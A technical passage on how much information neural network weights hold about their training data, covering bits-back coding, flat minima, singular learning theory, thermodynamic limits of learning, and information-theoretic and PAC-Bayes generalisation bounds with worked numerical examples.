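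This is the identity from the first section, with I(W;P) divided between rules and atomic facts. All three parts share the same capacity. Suppose a model has a million bits for 100,000 atomic facts, or 10 bits each. If rules take up half the capacity, 5 bits remain for each fact, and the minimum rate of false acceptances rises from 0.1% to 3.1%. A small gap between training and test error doesn't rule out the higher rate, because a model can apply its rules perfectly to new cases and still confuse atomic facts such as birthdays.

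Rules can also save space. A rule that marriage is mutual takes few bits and halves the number of marriage facts to store. Basareh and colleagues found that transformers could memorise more facts when the data contained symmetric relations, such as marriage, or facts that followed from two others. Whether a rule leaves more or less room for atomic facts depends on how many facts it saves the model from storing separately.

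Xu and colleagues tested the competition on transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters and 24,704 atomic facts. They used 16, 256 or 6,400 rules while keeping the number of training facts the same. Models learning 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size learning fewer, but the problem was smaller in larger models. The smaller models did best with an intermediate mixture of atomic and derived facts.

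These results agree with the theory, but they don't show that a shortage of space caused them. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring true fact, including derived facts the model had never seen. One failure to apply a rule could therefore lower the threshold and let through many false atomic claims, even if the model had stored the atomic facts well. More rules give more opportunities for such a failure. The researchers also didn't measure how many bits the rules and the facts occupied.

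## Weight precision, flat minima and the physical cost of learning

In the experiments on random strings, doubling the number of digits in each weight increased the information stored by only 9%. Most digits of a trained weight therefore make little difference to the model's predictions, and a count of bits should leave them out. One way to do this is to measure how far each weight can move before the predictions get noticeably worse. This distance depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights, which physicists have compared to an energy landscape.

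### Which entropy falls

Some accounts describe learning as a fall in entropy. Whether that is true depends on which entropy they mean.

Training doesn't change the entropy of the data. It only brings the loss on new data closer to it.

The entropy of the weights depends on what an observer knows. Suppose a weight starts at one of 256 possible values at random, so its entropy is 8 bits. Training then moves it to one of 16 neighbouring values, also at random, that fit the data equally well. For someone who knows the data, the entropy has fallen to 4 bits. For someone who doesn't, it may still be 8 bits, because other data would have led to a different block of 16. The difference of 4 bits is I(W;S). If the weight had started at zero instead of at random, its entropy would have risen during training for someone who didn't know the data. For someone who knew the random seed as well as the data,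 its entropy would always be zero.

Physical entropy measures uncertainty about the microscopic state of the computer and its surroundings. It rises during training because the computer turns electricity into heat. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, but one part of a system can lose entropy if the rest gains at least as much.

### Paying only for the digits that matter

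Specifying one of 256 values takes 8 bits, but the trained weight above contains only 4 bits about the data, because any of 16 values would have worked. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp explained how a sender can avoid wasting the other 4 bits, using a method known as the bits-back argument. The sender and receiver share the inputs and the training method, and the sender also has an unrelated message to deliver.

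1. The sender trains the model and finds the 16 values that fit the labels.
2. The sender uses the next 4 bits of the unrelated message to pick one of them.
3. The sender transmits that value in 8 bits, followed by the labels, encoded with the model's predictions.
4. The receiver decodes the labels, repeats the training and finds the same 16 values. The position of the chosen value among them gives the 4 bits of the unrelated message.

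Since 4 of the 8 bits also carried other data, the weight added only 4 bits to the message. More generally, let P be the prior over the weights and Q the distribution of acceptable values after training. Sending a value w takes log2(1/P(w)) bits and delivers log2(1/Q(w)) bits of other data. The average difference is KL(Q‖P), the length of the model part in the variational code.

Achille and colleagues point out that this is the number of bits needed to send the weights only if the data is sent with them. Without the labels, the receiver can't repeat the training and recover the 4 bits.

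The coin model shows how much weight precision minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the weight and the flips. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the weight is 0.847. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, and Q is a bell curve centred on 0.847 with a standard deviation of 0.069. The weight then takes 4.3 bits to encode, and the noise in it adds an average of 0.7 bits to the encoded flips. Halving the noise would add 1 bit to the weight and save only 0.5 bits on the flips. Doubling it would save 1 bit on the weight and add 2.2 bits to the flips. With a million flips, the best noise level falls to about 0.002, and the weight takes 9.3 bits. Both figures for the weight are close to the 4.38 and 9.36 bits calculated by a different method in the first section.

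Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to a whole classifier. They define its information content as the negative logarithm of the share of all weight settings that fit the training set without error. If one random network in a million fits, the content is about 20 bits, however many weights the network has. A sender could transmit a network that fits in nearly this few bits by sending the position of the first such network in a shared random list, much as in relative entropy coding.

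Part of the saving comes from symmetry. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. A layer of 1,000 units has about 2^8,529 possible orderings, so this symmetry saves about 8,529 bits. But if each unit connects to 1,000 others, the layer has a million weights, which take up 16 million bits at 16 bits each, so reordering explains very little of the saving. Bernstein and Yue instead consider infinitely wide networks, in which random weights produce outputs with a joint Gaussian distribution. The share of networks that fit the training data is then the probability that all the training outputs have the correct sign. They derive a finite upper limit on the information content, even though the number of weights is infinite.

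### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied similar reasoning to the weight settings where training stops. A flat minimum is a large region of weight settings over which the loss stays low, while in a sharp minimum even a small change to the weights raises the loss. Weights in a flat minimum can be specified with fewer digits, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that the networks there are simpler and should do better on new data. They also designed a training method that searches for flat minima.

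Fisher information measures how sensitive predictions are to the weights. If a weight moves by a small distance δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about

½ × F × δ² nats

where F is the Fisher information. For the coin model, F = p(1 − p), or 0.21 when the prediction p is 0.7. Moving the weight from 0.847 to 0.910 changes the prediction to 0.713. The formula puts the cost at 0.0006 bits per flip, which agrees with the first section. In a network, F is a matrix that covers every direction in which the weights can move together.

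Achille and colleagues use F to estimate the number of bits in the weights. If the prior and the noise are Gaussian, the best code adds little noise in directions where the loss curves steeply, so those directions need the most bits. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the curvature is close to F. In a small network trained to classify points on a plane, the logarithm of the determinant of F (roughly, the sum of the log sensitivities) grew as the network learned a more complicated boundary, with small bumps when it learned a new feature.

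This quantity still differs from I(W;S). Calculating F requires the inputs and the model's own predictions, but not the true labels. Even in the one-parameter model that learns the mean of 100 numbers, the Fisher estimate was orders of magnitude higher than the mutual information. Achille and colleagues connect the two through stability. I(W;S) depends on how far the final weights move when the sample changes, compared with how far they can move without harm. If replacing one photograph shifts the weights by much less than this tolerance, the weights contain little information about that photograph.

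They also argue that the noise in stochastic gradient descent tends to move weights out of sharp minima. In the one-parameter model, smaller batches led to flatter regions and lowered both measures. The formula behind the argument assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which isn't true of real training, so they rely on other people's results for the general case.

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that sharpness can change while the function a network computes stays the same. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. Suppose a unit with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. Its squared error is (uv − 1)². The curvature in the steepest direction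 is 4 at u = v = 1 and about 200 at u = 10 and v = 0.1. The two settings give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well despite the fifty-fold difference in sharpness.

One reply is that sharpness determines only part of the number of bits needed to describe a function. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, the large value of u alone means the second setting takes about 71 more bits to describe than the first. A sender would choose the shorter description. But the count then depends on the prior, and a prior centred on the second setting would reverse the result. Achille and colleagues accept that flatness alone may not explain generalisation, and say the same of stability.

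Another reply is that training doesn't treat the two settings alike. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), derive an "entropic loss" that stochastic gradient descent approximately minimises:

entropic loss ≈ loss + (η/4) × squared length of the gradient

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the labels in the example are noisy, so that an output of 1 is always too high or too low by 0.1. The average squared length of the gradient is then 0.08 at u = v = 1 and 4 at u = 10, v = 0.1. Both settings have the same ordinary loss, but the extra term gradually pushes the weights towards the balanced one. The sharp copies exist, but training tends to drift away from them.

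### Counting directions that don't matter

In the same example, the loss is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1, and both settings lie on it. Moving along the curve changes no prediction, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The usual way to estimate the volume of a low-loss region is to fit a bowl to its curvatures, but a bowl that is flat in one direction has infinite volume. A common remedy is to add a small number to every curvature. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to singular learning theory, criticises this remedy because it hides the directions that reduce the model's effective size.

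Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the volume directly. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the learning coefficient. In a round bowl with two weights, reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the area by the same factor, so λ = 1. A bowl with d weights has λ = d/2. In the valley around uv = 1, the same reduction in ε makes the low-loss strip 10 times narrower but no shorter, so λ = ½. Rescaling u and v changes the width of the valley but not the rate at which it shrinks, so λ is ½ at both settings and the objection to sharpness doesn't apply to it.

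Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn λ into a code length. With n examples, one can't reliably tell apart two models whose predictions differ by much less than 1/n in KL divergence. The sender therefore only has to specify the model to within about 1/n. The code gives short names to distributions that occupy a large share of the weight space and long names to those that occupy a small share. For large n, the two-part code exceeds an encoding based on the true distribution by approximately

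λ × log2 n bits

For a bowl this is (d/2) × log2 n, the classical result. Take a model with 1,000 weights and a million examples:

| | Learning coefficient | Model cost | Added when the sample doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction matters | 500 | about 9,970 bits | 500 bits |
| Many directions don't matter | 50 | about 997 bits | 50 bits |

These are only the leading terms. The full formula also has a smaller correction and a constant, which can be large in practice. The coin has λ = ½, so going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 flips should add ½ × log2(1,000) = 4.98 bits, which matches the increase from 4.38 to 9.36 bits in the first section.

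The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, neither of which holds for a language model. According to the introduction to the theory, the most serious concern is that the results describe Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings, whereas stochastic gradient descent follows one path through them. The introduction also distinguishes symmetries that exist throughout a network, such as rescaling, from those that arise only at particular settings. For example, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the network's output. Symmetries of this second kind allow λ to differ between two solutions in the same network.

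Urdshals and colleagues tested the link with compression on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models of up to 6.9 billion weights and many checkpoints saved during training. To estimate λ, they varied the weights randomly near their trained values and measured the average rise in loss, suitably scaled. In this estimate, each steep direction contributes ½ and a completely flat one contributes 0. Separately, they rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats per token.

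Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more values. The relationship was close to linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98, although the fits left out some checkpoints. But λ and the number of values both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated. Comparing models at the same stage of training but with different λ would be more convincing.

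The theory also predicts the number of bits per weight, with a leading term of

(λ/d) × log2(1/ε)

At a tolerance of 0.5 the logarithm is 1, and since λ is at most d/2, this term gives no more than half a bit per weight, so the smaller terms that the formula leaves out must matter a great deal. The derivation also compares only the volumes of a rounding cell and the low-loss region, and a cell of the right volume may not fit inside the region. For example, a valley 1 unit long and 0.001 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 0.032, but the square is 32 times wider than the valley. Rounding every weight to the same grid can't take full advantage of a flat direction that involves several weights at once.

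Estimates of λ are also sensitive to the procedure's settings, and nobody knows the true values for large transformers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that λ can rank checkpoints by compressibility than that it gives the correct number of bits.

### Does learning have to produce heat?

*The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that forming accurate beliefs is a physical process. A mind can gain mutual information with some part of the world only by interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. Otherwise, it could know where the fast molecules in a gas were without observing them, and use that knowledge to turn warm water into ice and electricity.

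The need for interaction is the physical counterpart of the chain P → S → W. The need for work can be explained by counting possible situations. Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, and a memory with four states has to record which. If the memory starts blank, there are four possible situations before the recording and four after it, so the recording needn't increase the total entropy. If the memory starts in an unknown state, there are 16 possible situations, and under the laws of physics two different situations never become the same one. The information about the memory's old contents has to go somewhere, usually into heat. On this view, the unavoidable work comes from clearing the memory. Yudkowsky mentions this description and considers the difference a matter of wording.

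Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, prove a limit of this kind for an artificial neuron. Its weights jiggle with thermal noise while a force pushes them towards values that suit the training labels. The neuron predicts each label as +1 or −1, also with some randomness. If one measures information in nats and energy in units of kT (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature), then

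information that the predictions carry about the labels ≤ rise in the entropy of the weights + heat released

The proof starts from a version of the second law for each weight. A weight can't gain more information about the labels than its rise in entropy plus the heat it releases. The noise is independent across weights, so these limits add up to a limit on the information in all the weights. The labels are independent too, so this total is at least the sum of the information the weights contain about each label separately. The labels influence the predictions only through the weights, so by the data processing inequality the predictions can't contain more information about the labels than the weights do.

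Goldt and Seifert define efficiency as the information learned divided by the right-hand side, so it can't exceed 1. In their simplest example, one weight learns one label. By their formulas, if a push makes the neuron right 98.9% of the time, its predictions carry 0.91 bits of information about the label. Applying the push suddenly releases 12.5 kT of heat, for an efficiency of about 5%. Building it up over 100 times the weight's natural settling time releases 0.25 kT, for an efficiency of 67%. With many weights and labels, a simple rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together never reached an efficiency of 1, even when the heat was close to zero, because the rule doesn't use all the information in its examples.

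The proof assumes that the push on a weight depends only on the examples and that weight. Gradient descent uses an error signal that depends on the neuron's predictions, and therefore on all the weights, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A follow-up, *Theoretical bound of the efficiency of learning* (2022), derives a stricter limit for a more general class of random processes and uses quantum dots and networks of living cells as examples.

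Such limits hardly matter in practice because real computers operate so far from them. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit whose value is unknown releases at least kT × ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. A model with 8 billion weights can hold about 3.6 GB, or 28.8 billion bits, by the previous section's estimate. Erasing that many bits has to release only about 8 × 10^−11 joules.

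Meta's model card for Llama 3 8B, a model of this size, reports 1.3 million processor-hours of training, with each processor drawing up to 700 watts. That comes to at most 910,000 kilowatt-hours, or 3.3 × 10^12 joules, which is about 4 × 10^22 times Landauer's minimum.

Most of this gap comes from the amount of computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which comes to about 7 × 10^23 operations for 15 trillion tokens. If each one discarded a 16-bit result, the minimum energy would be around 33,000 joules, enough to bring a small cup of water almost to the boil. The chips use about 100 million times that minimum for the same operations. A faster learning method would reduce the number of operations, and better hardware would reduce the energy for each one, but neither is close to a limit set by the number of bits learned.

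### Weights as atoms

Other researchers apply the mathematics of thermodynamics to training, regardless of the chips' physical temperature. They treat the weights like atoms and the loss like energy.

Vanchurin (2020), in *Towards a theory of machine learning*, proposed a "second law of learning" under which total entropy falls until the network reaches equilibrium. This is compatible with the ordinary second law because the entropy flows out of the network. But his entropy describes the states of the neurons, whereas the codes above measure the entropy of the weights. He tested parts of the theory on two small networks that classified handwritten digits, and both behaved as he expected. The same work considers whether the whole universe might be a neural network, but these experiments don't support that idea.

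The theory of Ziyin and colleagues is closer to ordinary training. It predicts that batch noise and finite steps break continuous symmetries, such as rescaling, but preserve discrete ones, such as swapping two units. It also predicts that gradients become balanced across parts of the network, much as thermal energy spreads evenly over the possible motions of a gas. Recording gradients during training would test this. Ziyin and colleagues use the theory to explain why training sometimes moves towards sharper regions and sometimes towards flatter ones, and offer a proof that different networks come to represent data in similar ways. The entropic loss is an approximation for small learning rates, so these results are most reliable when the learning rate is small.

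Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct test in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. They define entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and a given test performance. They estimated this volume for many combinations of loss and performance, using methods from molecular simulation. This let them compare the typical weight setting at each training loss with the average result of stochastic gradient descent at the same loss.

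One task was to separate two spirals of coloured points with 40 training examples and a network of at least 116 weights. Others were predicting house prices, recognising digits from 250 training images, and predicting a property of polymers from their chemical formulas. In the first three tasks, the typical setting did better on new data than ordinary training. In the polymer task, where only the last part of a pretrained model was trainable, it did slightly better or about the same.

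If most of the settings that fit the data also do well on new data, gradient descent doesn't need a special ability to find them. Yang and colleagues suggest that its noise may favour regions of large volume, but if it did so strongly, ordinary training should have matched the typical settings in the small networks too. The typical settings' advantage over ordinary training shrank as networks became wider. It disappeared on a version of the spiral task in a network with layers of 1,000 units and more than a million weights, trained with a different method called Adam. The experiments therefore give no reason to replace ordinary training of wide networks with a method that seeks high entropy. They don't show how models with billions of weights compare with a typical setting, since the largest networks Yang and colleagues sampled had about a million weights.

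## Information in the weights and the gap between training and test error

A model that fits its training sample may still do badly on new data. The difference between its error on new data and its error on the sample is the generalisation gap. The number of bits that the weights hold about the sample limits how large this gap can be on average. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved the original version of this limit for an analyst who examines many results and reports the most striking one. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended it to learning algorithms in general:

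expected gap ≤ √(2σ² × I(W;S) / n)

Here n is the number of examples, I(W;S) is in nats, and σ describes how widely the error on one example can vary. If errors lie between 0 and 1, σ is ½ and the right-hand side becomes √(I(W;S)/2n).

### Deriving the bound

The proof compares real pairs, each consisting of a trained model and the sample it was trained on, with shuffled pairs, in which the model was trained on a different, independent sample. The sample in a shuffled pair is therefore new data for the model. If the weights contained no information about their training sample, real and shuffled pairs would have the same distribution. The KL divergence between the two distributions equals I(W;S).

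A standard inequality, due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, limits how much an average can change between two distributions with a given KL divergence. For any quantity F,

average of F over real pairs ≤ KL divergence + ln(average of e^F over shuffled pairs)

Let F be λ times the amount by which the model's error on the sample falls below its error on new data, where λ is any positive number. Over real pairs, F averages λ times the gap. Over shuffled pairs, only luck makes the two errors differ. The difference averages zero and varies at worst like a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√n, for which the last term is λ²σ²/2n. So

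λ × gap ≤ I(W;S) + λ²σ²/(2n)

Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the bound.

### Ten bits, two very different gaps

The coin model's weight holds 9.97 bits, or 6.91 nats, of information about its 1,000 flips. If we measure its error on a flip as the squared difference between the predicted probability of heads and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), the bound on the average gap between training and test error is √(6.91/2,000) = 0.059. The true average gap is 0.0003.

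Part of the excess is easy to remove. The theorem treats the distribution as fixed, so the bound only has to include the accidental part of the information, I(W;S | P). For the coin this is 5.59 bits, and the bound falls to 0.044. Information in the weight about the coin itself doesn't raise the bound. Russo and Zou make the same distinction when they call the quantity in their bound "bad information usage".

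*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) bounds the gap using the information the weights contain about each example separately, rather than about the whole sample. The final weight reveals only about 0.0007 bits about any single flip to someone who knows the bias but not the other flips. This lowers the bound again, to 0.016, still about 50 times the true gap.

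The rest of the excess arises because the coin's weight records a count that hardly affects the training error. The bound is closer to the actual gap when all the information goes into improving the training score. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 useless yes-or-no predictors, each right half the time by chance, on 1,000 examples and keeps the one with the best score. The choice again carries about 10 bits, so the bound is again 0.059. The best predictor will typically get about 55.1% of the examples right, which is 0.051 above the accuracy expected on new examples.

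Choosing with some randomness reduces the gap between training and test error. If the analyst picks at random from the best 100 predictors, the choice contains 3.3 bits of information about the training data, the bound on the gap is 0.034, and the actual gap is about 0.028. Russo and Zou prove that bounds of this kind become exact for bell-shaped scores as the number of candidates grows.

For neural networks, the bound is usually far too large to be useful. If a million weights hold 3.6 bits each and the sample has 50,000 examples, the bound is about 5, but the gap can't exceed 1 when the error is between 0 and 1. The bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if the weights hold less than about 1,400 bits about the whole sample, or 0.03 bits per example.

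### One network, true labels and random labels

Any explanation of generalisation has to account for an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same optimiser and settings. All the networks in the paper's table reached at least 99.8% accuracy on their training labels, whether the labels were true or random.

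| Network | Test accuracy after true labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, 1.65 million weights | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet, 1.39 million weights | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, 1.74 million weights | 52.4% | 10.5% |

Networks took longer to fit random labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95% accuracy on random labels. Networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

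The experiment rules out explanations that depend only on the network and the optimiser, since these were the same in both runs. Any upper bound on the gap based on them alone must also hold for the random-label run, where the gap is about 90 percentage points, so the bound can't be lower than that for true labels. This limit applies to the usual measures of how many labellings a type of network can fit, and to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one example can change the result in the worst case, whatever the labels are.

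Zhang and colleagues also trained the Inception network without two standard methods for discouraging overfitting, random cropping of the training images and weight decay. Its test accuracy on true labels was 85.8%, compared with 89.1% when both were used. These methods help, but most of the generalisation occurs without them.

I(W;S) can differ between the two runs because it depends on the data as well as on the network. The bound can also be rearranged to give the least information that could produce a given gap. If the gaps in the experiment are typical, the Inception network must hold at least 117,000 bits about a sample with random labels and at least 2,900 bits about one with true labels. This fits the results but doesn't explain them, because the bound would still allow the network trained on true labels to hold a million bits.

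Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the experiment with random labels doesn't contradict the classical theorems. The theorems guarantee a small gap when the set of models that training can reach is simple, and the experiment shows that this set isn't simple. A model from a complex set may still generalise, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

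They also point out that the gap cannot shrink to zero when a network fits noisy data perfectly. If 5% of new labels are unpredictable, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 5 percentage points, however large its training set. By the bound above, its weights must hold at least 0.007 bits of information per training example, so the total grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set.

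### Which examples did the model train on?

I(W;S) can be infinite even when learning is easy. Suppose patients need treatment if a blood measurement exceeds some unknown threshold. After seeing 1,000 patients, a learner sets its threshold at the lowest measurement among those who needed treatment. It makes no training errors and misclassifies about one new patient in 1,000. But the threshold, its only weight, is an exact copy of one patient's measurement, which can have infinitely many digits.

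Choosing a different rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, describe a proof that any learner of this type that fits its sample without errors has unbounded I(W;S) for some distributions of real numbers. Their alternative measures how well someone could recognise the training examples in a line-up:

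1. Draw n pairs of examples from the distribution.
2. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two joins the sample.
3. Train the model on the n chosen examples.
4. Show an observer all the pairs and the trained weights, but not the coin tosses.

The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the number of bits the weights give this observer about the tosses. It can't exceed n bits. For errors between 0 and 1, the bound is

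expected gap ≤ √(2 × CMI / n)

with CMI in nats.

In the medical example, the observer looks up the learned threshold among the 2,000 measurements. This reveals that the patient with that measurement was in the sample and that any patient between the true and learned thresholds wasn't. The lowest measurement above the true threshold had a 1/2 chance of being in the sample, and therefore of being the learned threshold. The next lowest had a chance of about 1/4, and so on. The entropy of this distribution is 2 bits, so the bound on the gap is 0.053, even though I(W;S) is infinite.

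Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a sharper bound for models that fit their sample perfectly. The expected test error of these models is at most 3 × CMI/n, which is 0.004 here, while the true value is 0.001. Steinke and Zakynthinou also show that several older ways of proving generalisation, including differential privacy and limits on the complexity of the set of models, imply limits on CMI.

For a large network, CMI can be almost as uninformative as I(W;S). An observer who knows the random seed could retrain the network on every possible selection from the pairs and find the one that reproduces the weights exactly. Whether or not the network generalises, this would reveal all n bits unless different selections gave identical weights. Jagielski and colleagues used the same idea, one example at a time, to attack a small image classifier.

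### Counting only what the predictions reveal

*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) avoids this problem by letting the observer see only the model's predictions on the pairs, not its weights. The data processing inequality guarantees that the predictions reveal no more than the weights do, and they may reveal far less. The bound still holds because the gap depends on the weights only through the predictions. It can also be applied to each pair separately, which usually makes the information easier to estimate.

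Suppose a classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies a fraction e of new images, and that the two images in each pair are equally difficult. An observer who sees only which predictions are right learns nothing from a pair if both are right. If one is wrong, the observer learns one bit, because the misclassified image can't have been in the training sample. The observer therefore learns e bits per pair on average, and the bound is √(2 ln 2 × e).

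| Case | True gap | Bound from right and wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 1% test error | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Inception, true labels | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Inception, random labels | 0.90 | 1.12 |

These bounds separate true from random labels, which no measure of the architecture alone can do. But the calculation starts from the test error, so it doesn't predict how well the network will generalise. Harutyunyan also estimated the information in trained networks' predictions experimentally, using a network that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s and a larger network, pretrained on other images, that he fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The resulting bounds were small enough to be informative. His estimates require repeated training on different selections from the pairs, and anyone with those extra examples could simply measure the test error.

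*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) measures a related quantity for models that generate images. The quantity is how much information one generated image gives about which of several models, each trained on a different sample, produced it. A single image can identify a model that copies its training images, but it gives almost no information if all the models have learned the same distribution.

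Pai and colleagues trained networks with 6.7 million to 83 million weights on N ImageNet images, with N ranging from 10 to 100,000. When N was small, the models copied their training images and the information was near its maximum. As N grew, the information fell gradually over more than a tenfold increase in N, then roughly in proportion to 1/N until it reached a small floor. Larger networks needed more images before they stopped copying. The floor arises partly because even models trained on identical data differ a little. Each value was estimated from only four trained models, though in a test on another data set, using ten models gave nearly the same curve.

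### Codes chosen before the data

The bounds so far describe an average over many samples, but an engineer usually has one sample and one trained model. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to that situation. They are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because they hold for all but a small fraction δ of samples, and "Bayes" because they use a prior over models, as Bayesian statistics does.

The simplest version uses a code for models that someone fixes before seeing the data. For any one model, the chance that its training error falls below its true error by more than g is at most e^(−2ng²). Give a model whose codeword has L bits a share 2^−L of the allowed failure probability δ. In a code of the kind the weather clerk used, these shares add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model therefore satisfies

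gap ≤ √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Any model that training selects will have a small gap between training and test error if its codeword is short. A small number of parameters does not ensure a small gap. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall that the family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, yet can match any labelling of suitably placed points. Matching more points takes more digits of α, and those digits make the codeword longer.

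If a model makes no training errors, the guarantee is much stronger. Bernstein and Yue use a version based on the share of random networks that fit the sample perfectly. A network that misclassifies 10% of new examples has a chance of 0.9^50,000, or about 1 in 2^7,600, of classifying 50,000 examples correctly by luck. If one random network in 2^1,000 fits the sample, almost none of those can be lucky bad ones. The formal result is

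ln(1/(1 − error)) ≤ (information content + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

where the error is the average over all networks that fit, the information content is in nats, and the task has two classes. With 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, an information content of 1,000 bits guarantees an average error of at most 1.4%, and 10,000 bits guarantees 13%.

Any given network has a 2^−n chance of matching n random yes-or-no labels, so the information content is typically about n bits. This bound on the error is then close to 50%, which is correct for random labels. Bernstein and Yue found that their bounds for infinitely wide networks were informative and correlated with the performance of real networks of finite width. But the result applies to typical networks that fit the data, and gradient descent may find atypical ones.

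Xu and Raginsky show that a prior can also guide training. Their learner picks weights at random, with probability proportional to the prior times e^(−β × training error). When errors lie between 0 and 1, the expected gap between training and test error is at most β/(2n) for n training examples. A lower β therefore reduces overfitting, but it also makes the learner less responsive to the data. If the best weights have a prior probability of one in a million and there are 50,000 examples, a suitable β keeps the expected test error within 0.024 of the best. The same formula gives no useful guarantee if the best weights take 100,000 bits to describe.

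How tight the bound is therefore depends on the choice of code. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that it is tight only if the models that fit real data have short descriptions in the chosen code, and that the theorem doesn't explain why they should. This is a fair objection to using the bound as a complete explanation of why deep learning works, but the guarantee still holds for a model that does have a short description.

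### Bounds for language models

Large language models have very many weights, but they also have far more training data. The model from the earlier section has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Sending every weight in full, at 16 bits each, takes 128 billion bits. If each token were an independent example, the bound on the gap would be 0.05, with error measured on a scale from 0 to 1. At 3.6 bits per weight, it would be 0.03.

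Tokens in the same document aren't independent, though. If each document of 1,000 tokens counts as one example, there are only 15 billion examples, and the bound for 16-bit weights rises to 1.7. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds for language models of roughly GPT-2's size by training only a small number of parameters, using a variant of LoRA. This made the models compressible enough to make up for the smaller number of independent examples.

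Cross-entropy loss causes another difficulty because a token's surprisal has no upper limit. Mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing fixes this. With 1% guessing over 50,000 possible tokens, surprisal can't exceed 22.3 bits. But the bound grows in proportion to this maximum, from 0.03 to about 0.6 bits per token, which is large compared with a loss of 1 to 3 bits.

In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues addressed both problems. They counted tokens without assuming that the tokens are independent, using the fact that the difference between each token's surprisal and its expected value, given the earlier tokens, averages zero. Their bound also uses the measured variance of the loss, which is much smaller than the worst case. When developers increase model size and data in proportion, parameters per token stay constant, while the variance and the loss from rounding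 the weights both fall. The bound on the gap therefore shrinks as models grow.

The guarantee covers only how well the model would predict freshly sampled next tokens after passages in its training data. It doesn't directly cover new documents, let alone whether the model's answers are true.

### A small gap despite millions of accidental bits

If the weights hold few bits about the training sample, the gap between training and test error is small, but the gap can also be small when they hold many. Estimating an average illustrates this. Each example is a list of a million numbers, each set to +0.001 or −0.001 by a fair coin toss. The model is also a list of a million numbers, and its loss on an example is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. This loss is convex (a single bowl with no separate valleys), so gradient descent on 1,000 examples settles at their average.

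The model generalises very well. Its expected loss is 0.999 on the training examples and 1.001 on new ones, and the lowest possible expected loss on new examples is 1. Yet each weight holds about 6.0 accidental bits, like the fair coin's weight in the first section, so together the weights hold 6 million bits about the sample. Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap is 183, although the true gap is 0.002 and the loss can only range from 0 to 4.

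The repairs don't help, because these measures depend on how reliably an observer can tell training examples from new ones, regardless of how small the difference in loss is. The observer can calculate the model's loss on each example in the line-up. The loss is about 0.999 on training examples and about 1.001 on new ones, with random variation of only about 0.00006 either way. The losses alone therefore identify practically every training example, and CMI is close to its maximum of 1,000 bits.

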